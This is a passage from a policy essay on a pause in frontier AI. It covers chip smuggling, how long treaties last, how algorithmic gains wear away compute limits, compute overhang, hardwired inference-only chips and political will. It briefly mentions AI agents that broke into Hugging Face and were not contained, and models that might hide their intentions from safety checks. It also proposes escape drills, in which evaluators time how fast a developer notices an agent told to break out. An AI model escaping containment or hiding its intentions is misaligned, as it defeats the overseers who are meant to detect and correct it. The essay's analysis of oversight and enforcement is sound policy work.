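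This has a safety downside. Companies with fewer chips are more likely to turn to neuralese, in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read, instead of running very large models that reason in readable text. Davidson replies that researchers will have to learn to align such systems eventually. Software is also easier to steal or leak than a data centre, so secret projects would benefit more from it. He proposes better security, and algorithms that work only at very large scale or on special chips.

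He isn't sure which route is safer, but software leaves more options open because a government that started with it could still build more data centres later. If it started with data centres and then found that nobody could reliably monitor or destroy them, it would have to persuade their owners to give up something extremely valuable. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred a similar plan and thought strict limits on the supply of chips could alone gain 15 to 30 years.

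### Chips that inspectors miss

Even a perfect agreement on data centres would cover only the chips inspectors had found. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo expects inspectors to miss only about 1.5 per cent of chips because about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare.

The 1.5 per cent figure looks optimistic because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, says its findings on diverted chips almost certainly understate the total, because they cover only six months of government records and only the chips named in them.

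If the 660,000 smuggled chips are a third of China's total, the total is about two million. Inspectors could miss no more than 1.5 per cent of that, or 30,000 chips, so they would have to find over 95 per cent of the smuggled chips even if they found every legal one. That may still be possible, because smuggled chips are most useful for AI in large groups, and 30,000 H100s would draw something like 40 megawatts, which is hard to disguise. The Chinese government might also know where most of the smuggled chips are, though it would have to be willing to say so.

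The AI Futures Project's estimate that a secret project would need more than ten years to become dangerous also depends on what the secret project starts with. If spies stole the weights of a top-expert-level model, the secret project would already have AI researchers and would probably need much less time. *AI 2040* advises companies not to release their weights for this reason. The more legal data centres a country builds, the less a secret project with hidden chips matters by comparison, but the faster AI would advance if the deal collapsed.

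### What an early pause would still have to guard

An early pause carries milder versions of the same dangers. A thief who stole today's best weights would get a very good assistant that still can't run AI research on its own. The advantage would also be short-lived, since the best freely downloadable models are only about four months behind Anthropic's. Nobody would have human-level AI to help them seize power. If the pause collapsed, whoever broke it would still have to automate AI research before an intelligence explosion could begin.

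But an early pause would have risks too. Companies would still hold the kind of agents that broke into Hugging Face, which they have already failed to contain. Rivals outside the pause would be close behind, so the leader would have less time before they caught up. If chip production continued, the stockpile would grow during an early pause too, and the final stretch to superintelligence would go faster once somebody resumed development. An early pause that lasted for decades would also give secret projects more time than a short late one.

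The larger difference is in the consequences of a security failure. A company that lost control of a 2026 model might suffer an expensive attack, learn from it and continue the pause, whereas a similar failure with top-expert-level AI could end the pause.

### When a late hold would be acceptable

A developer could show it was ready for a late hold by passing tests in advance. An outside team with the skills of a major intelligence service could try repeatedly to steal the weights, including by recruiting staff. Evaluators could secretly instruct an agent to try to escape, and record how long the company took to notice. OpenAI did not notice the July attack until a week after it ended. During a hold, a developer would have to notice within minutes or hours.

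The company would also need rules to stop any single person from using the models alone. The rules could require several people from different institutions to approve unusual requests, and outside auditors could check the records. If a government were in charge of the models, some auditors would have to answer to courts or the legislature, because a president who controlled both the models and the auditors would face no real check.

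An international hold would also need a limit on chips, because more computing power would make an explosion faster. Suppose an explosion would take 60 days with the computing power available when the hold began, and governments wanted at least a week to detect a breakout and respond. If ten times the computing power makes progress three times faster, they could let computing power grow about 90-fold. If it makes progress five times faster, the limit would be about 22-fold. In *AI 2040*, computing power grows 100-fold by 2033, which exceeds both limits.

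Smaller penalties would probably work better than a threat to destroy most of the economy. If a country refused an inspection, its rival could withhold the encrypted messages from a tenth of the country's chips for a week, then from more if the refusal continued. The chips would start working again once the inspectors got in, so a government could undo a mistake. Governments would be much more likely to use a penalty like that, and could test it on one data centre before anyone had top-expert-level AI.

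## How long could a pause last, and does an early one use up a later one?

If governments could hold a pause for thirty years, its exact start date would matter fairly little, as long as it began before anyone built a dangerous model. Researchers could spend the first few years studying weak models and still have decades left. But a pause that can last only two or three years has to begin when those years will do the most good.

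### How long countries keep to a pause

A country can pause alone until its rivals catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had no American work to follow. Chinese companies train on the output of American models and copy methods that American labs have shown to work. If American labs stopped, Chinese companies would soon run out of new work to copy, though they could still learn from existing models. An American pause could therefore probably last longer than the present gap of six to seven months, perhaps up to a year.

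Lifland thinks the world needs many years, which would require an agreement. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that any deal with China should achieve its aims within a decade or two, because arms control agreements tend not to last much longer. The best-known ones lasted between two and 31 years.

| Agreement | Period in effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
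| INF Treaty on medium-range missiles | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | December 1994 – December 2009 | It expired |
| New START | February 2011 – February 2026 | Russia suspended it in 2023, then it expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | January 2016 – May 2018 | The United States withdrew |

START I and New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia for about 30 years, with a 14-month gap between the treaties. New START was also weaker in its last years. The two countries stopped inspecting each other's bases in March 2020 because of Covid and never resumed.

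President Trump withdrew from the Iran deal even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. A new government can end an agreement that is working, and a ten-year pause that began in 2027 would have to survive three American presidential elections. Lifland guesses that a deal has a 35 to 40 per cent chance of failing within five years. If the yearly risk stays constant, the deal would have even odds of lasting about seven or eight years, half as long as either START treaty lasted.

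Arms control is only a rough guide to how long an AI pause would last. A country that secretly continued AI development might gain a decisive advantage, whereas hiding a few more warheads gains little for a country that already has thousands. Nuclear treaties also required little of private companies. But an AI pause would need only two countries to agree at first, and both could keep using the AI they already had.

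The Iran deal is the closest comparison because it limited a technology with civilian uses. Its negotiators judged it by breakout time, the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb if it broke the deal. The limits raised this from two or three months to about a year. *AI breakout time* applies the same idea to a pause. Each new model helps developers build the next, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous model takes less time than the fifth before it. A pause that begins nearer the threshold therefore gives other countries less time to respond to a violation.

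### How better algorithms wear away a limit

An AI treaty can also stop working while everyone obeys it. Suppose governments ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation, and researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with less. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, it falls by a factor of *gᵗ* over *t* years. With *g* = 3, training the same model after five years takes 1/243 as much computation (3⁵ = 243).

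| Yearly gain in efficiency | Fall after 5 years | Fall after 10 years | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 8-fold | 58-fold | 11 years |
| 2 times | 32-fold | 1,000-fold | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 243-fold | 59,000-fold | 4.2 years |

The threefold figure that Scher and colleagues cite is close to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI. That study found that the computation needed to reach a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Its range was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it misses gains from later techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It also comes from years when companies were spending heavily on research, so gains would probably be slower during a pause that restricted research.

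The margin between the limit and the first dangerous model matters as much as the speed. Suppose a dangerous model would need 100 times the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, which took about 100,000 chips several months. Training it in the same time would take ten million chips today. With a threefold yearly gain, it would take about 41,000 chips after five years and about 170 after ten. At that rate, each extra tenfold margin makes the limit last about two years longer. An earlier pause has a wider margin, so the same treaty would restrain dangerous AI for longer.

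*How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 paper, covers how governments could enforce such agreements. A post by its authors, *Is a pause enforceable*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police. Controls on new chips hold up better than most policies. *How to Catch a GPU* finds no particular number of chips at which tracking new production stops working, though smaller training runs need fewer chips, which smugglers could steal more easily.

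Governments could slow this erosion by banning the research behind it, but the ban would be hard to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a country could run forbidden experiments on a small secret cluster, then use the results in permitted training at a monitored data centre. Inspectors could check the training data there for signs of this. They could also automatically screen requests to existing models, but running a model takes relatively few chips, so the screening would help only if it covered nearly every cluster.

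A discovery that undermined the limits would also be very hard to undo. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could recover it. It rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible, the spread of training across many separate sites as difficult to reverse, and new methods that don't need huge training runs as almost impossible to reverse.

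### The jump when a pause ends

A long pause could also make AI advance more suddenly afterwards. If factories keep making chips while nobody trains larger models, computing power accumulates, which is called compute overhang. If the supply of computing power doubled every year during a five-year pause, the first training run afterwards could be 32 times larger than the last one before it. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the run's effective size would be 7,776 times that of the last one. Without a pause, companies would have reached that level through a series of models, and researchers could have found faults in each before anyone built the next.

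The jump would be much smaller if governments also limited chips and research. With no growth in the supply of chips, the figure in this example would fall from 7,776 to 243. If limits on research also held the yearly gain in efficiency to 1.5 times, it would fall to about eight. In 2023, *We're Not Ready* favoured something close to this, ideally a worldwide pause on all investment in, and work on, more capable AI.

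Overhang is mainly a danger when a pause breaks down. If a pause ended as planned, regulators could require each new training run to be at most three times larger, in effective terms, than the one before. Companies would then need nine runs to cover the whole 7,776-fold increase, and researchers could examine every model along the way. But nobody would follow such a rule if the pause collapsed because a country had left.

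People sometimes compare AI with technologies that did not leap ahead after a delay. A reader of the research group AI Impacts' analysis of this question thought the comparison might be misleading. Most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, so little builds up while that research is stopped. AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models.

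An overhang would be less dangerous after an early pause than after a late one of the same length, because companies would not yet have models able to do AI research on the extra chips.

### Building the pause into the chips

Fithian, Holliday and their colleagues proposed a ten-year "hardwired pause" in an October 2026 working paper. It is meant to prevent both problems by having factories switch to inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations needed for training. Holliday told Nautilus that the chips could also block any model that had not passed safety standards. Some could have an approved model's weights built into the circuits.

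Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen wrote in Mint that governments would phase out the older chips once enough new ones were available, so that nobody could use the old ones to restart the race. They also suggested international "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for openly declared work. They thought such a pause could last ten years or longer, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

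They rely on how few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced machines for printing them. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German firm. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. Fithian also told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

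If training efficiency tripled every year, training a model like Astra would take about two chips after ten years instead of 100,000. A limit would last that long only if gains slowed sharply or if dangerous models needed far more computation than Astra did. The plan should slow these gains, because researchers without training-capable chips could not easily test new training methods. But existing models could still suggest methods, and a country with hidden chips could test them.

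The period before the new chips arrive is a more immediate problem. Governments would have to confirm that existing chips were only running models, and Fithian acknowledges that the tools for this are still in development. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes what its author would need to see before being confident that such checks would substantially slow training. One of three methods would be enough:

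- chips prove that they are spending more than 95 per cent of their computation on declared work;
- operators wipe the chips' memory every few minutes;
- inspectors recompute a model's outputs closely enough that hidden data could take up less than 0.01 per cent of the traffic.

The author knew of no prototype that reached any of these levels.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying mainly on such checks, though she does not think them useless. Governments could instead verify that training stays within agreed limits. This is probably harder, but it would let some training continue and make a pause easier to leave gradually. Under the hardwired plan, a government that wanted to resume would first have to restart production of training chips, which could take years, though the delay would keep the overhang small.

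Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge other weaknesses in their proposal. American and Chinese leaders might lack the patience to keep cooperating, the count of existing chips might be incomplete, and the companies that owned the approved models could become monopolies. They answer the first point by treating the pause as a repeated game, in which a country that cheats for a quick gain loses the benefits of future cooperation. This argument works only if no single act of cheating is decisive, so it supports an early pause better than one that begins when a cheating country could reach superintelligence within months.

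### Whether political will runs out

A pause that governments could enforce for ten years still needs people willing to start it. Some supporters of waiting think there is a fixed supply of this willingness, and fear that an early pause that seems needless would use it up before the important one. Grace expects an early pause to make a later one easier, because it would train the inspectors and establish the laws and habits that the later one would need.

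The campaign for the 2023 letter partly tested the first view. A commenter quoted in *AI pause can be the best course of action* predicted that if GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7 came out and nothing terrible happened, pausing would become a "laughing stock" just when the world needed it. Some critics did react this way. When Anthropic called for a way to slow AI in June 2026, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) pointed out that humans were "still around" three years after the letter and that American unemployment was only 4.3 per cent.

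But GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra both came out without a catastrophe, and support for slowing down was far stronger by the autumn of 2026 than in 2023. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October AP-NORC poll in which only 8 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too slowly. The attack on Hugging Face mattered more than the letter's failed warnings. The letter never produced a pause, though, so it shows only that a failed campaign for one need not discredit the idea.

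Actual pauses in other fields are better evidence of how long a pause could last. In January 2012, scientists who were making bird flu spread more easily between mammals agreed to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function research of this kind on influenza and the SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest projects. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another pause.

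The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research came before any disaster, so it could easily have looked needless, yet it did not prevent another pause in 2025. This only modestly supports Grace's view, because the 2025 order owed more to suspicions that Covid had come from a laboratory than to the earlier review system. The two pauses also affected few scientists and hardly any investors.

Covid measures burdened the public far more. England imposed three national lockdowns in less than a year, and the government reused rules and payment schemes from the first in the other two, as Grace would expect. But resentment grew, and by the autumn of 2021 about half of American states had passed laws limiting the powers of public-health officials. A government can repeat a burdensome measure while people still see the danger, but once the danger fades, voters may take away its power to impose the measure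 again. Resistance to an early AI pause would probably come more from companies and investors than from voters.

In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed within weeks, and in October the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb ever tested. Two years later the three countries signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground, which is still in force. The pause ended in the kind of burst that people who worry about overhang fear, but the three countries were still willing to make a stronger agreement. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 probably did more to bring about the treaty than the experience of pausing did.

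OpenAI's record fits Grace's view best. Its second pause in 2026 came much faster than its first and covered more of its work, perhaps partly because the company had just been through one. Both pauses were short and did the company little harm, so they are better evidence of how quickly an organisation learns to stop than of whether voters would accept a second long pause.

In all these cases, the will to pause rose and fell with events, so it doesn't behave much like a fixed budget. An early pause would still carry a political risk if people could easily see its downsides but not the reasons for it. Irving's version of a pause limits that risk because the company that pauses resumes if its rivals carry on.

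### Whether an early pause might never end

Matthew Barnett raised the opposite worry in the Effective Altruism Forum's 2023 debate, estimating a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years through laws with no fixed end date. He distinguished moratoriums that soon ended, such as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 gain-of-function pause, from those that became permanent, such as the bans on human cloning. Germany's 2011 pause on nuclear power was meant to last three months, but the country closed its last reactors in 2023.

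Barnett thinks an AI pause could easily join the second group. If companies have to prove that a model is safe, they may never manage it, because the model might hide its intentions. Overhang would make governments afraid to resume, and people who feared for their jobs would defend the ban.

He also argues that a long pause would need increasing surveillance. In 2023 a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP cost around $1 million. The price of computation has halved every two to three years, so about a decade of ordinary progress would cancel out even an elevenfold price increase caused by a ban on better chips. Better algorithms would reduce the cost of dangerous AI much faster. Barnett concludes that sustaining a ban for more than a few decades would require something like a global police state. *AI pause will likely backfire*, from the same debate, warns that the institutions needed to enforce a global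 pause could lead to permanent tyranny.

If enforcement gets harder every year, a pause will tend to fall apart unless governments deliberately choose much more intrusive controls. This is a strong argument against a ban lasting several decades, but the same difficulty also makes an accidental permanent pause less likely. The people running the pause would face that choice repeatedly and could decide to end it.

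A newer version of the worry is that a pause would drive away investment. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI advances through steadily cheaper computing and through growing investment, which depends on confidence. A pause would break that confidence, and investors would be slow to return, leaving only cheaper computing to drive progress. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

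On 14 September, after Amodei called for pacing, Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent, Intel's 6 per cent, and those of SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, 11 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). An analyst quoted in the article did not expect a pause to cause a "material slowdown" in growth. Two months later, investors still bought heavily into the listing of Anthropic, which Amodei heads. Investment therefore survived talk of a pause, but investors were probably betting that no real pause would happen, so this doesn't show that investment would survive one.

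Even if wolajacy is right about investors, AI progress would slow rather than stop. The price of computation halves every two to three years, so a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost $100 million in 13 to 20 years, even without better algorithms. Funding for AI research dried up in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and eventually returned both times. The likely result is a delay of one or two decades, which matters a great deal to people who are old or ill. The collapse that wolajacy fears would also prevent most of the overhang, since nobody would be stockpiling chips.

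### What would settle these questions

How quickly limits erode is the easiest to measure. Each year, a government institute could pay two teams to match a fixed model, such as GPT-6 Astra, with as little computation as possible, with one team working under the research restrictions a treaty would impose. If the restricted team's efficiency gains stayed below about 1.5 times a year, a fixed limit could hold for more than a decade. If they stayed close to three times a year, governments would have to lower the limit regularly or plan for a much shorter pause.

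Engineers could test the hardwired pause by building a batch of inference-only chips and paying experts to try to train a model on them. Replacing the old chips would take years, and in the meantime somebody would need to build a working check that met one of the three thresholds.

The overhang is harder to test in advance. Anthropic's postponed training run will give a little evidence when it begins, since outsiders with access could compare its size with what the company had planned for November. A much larger run would suggest that computing power and methods accumulated even during a six-week delay.

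Pollsters could test the fixed-budget argument by asking the same people, before a short trial halt and several months after it, whether they would support a longer one. A clear fall in support among people who had backed the trial would favour saving the pause for later.

No experiment can show whether a pause would last forever, but a law that expired after three years unless legislators renewed it would be much less likely to become permanent by neglect. It would also let opponents end the pause on a set date by doing nothing. How often legislators renewed the law, and whether they did so after debating new evidence or out of habit, would show whether permanence or expiry was the greater danger.
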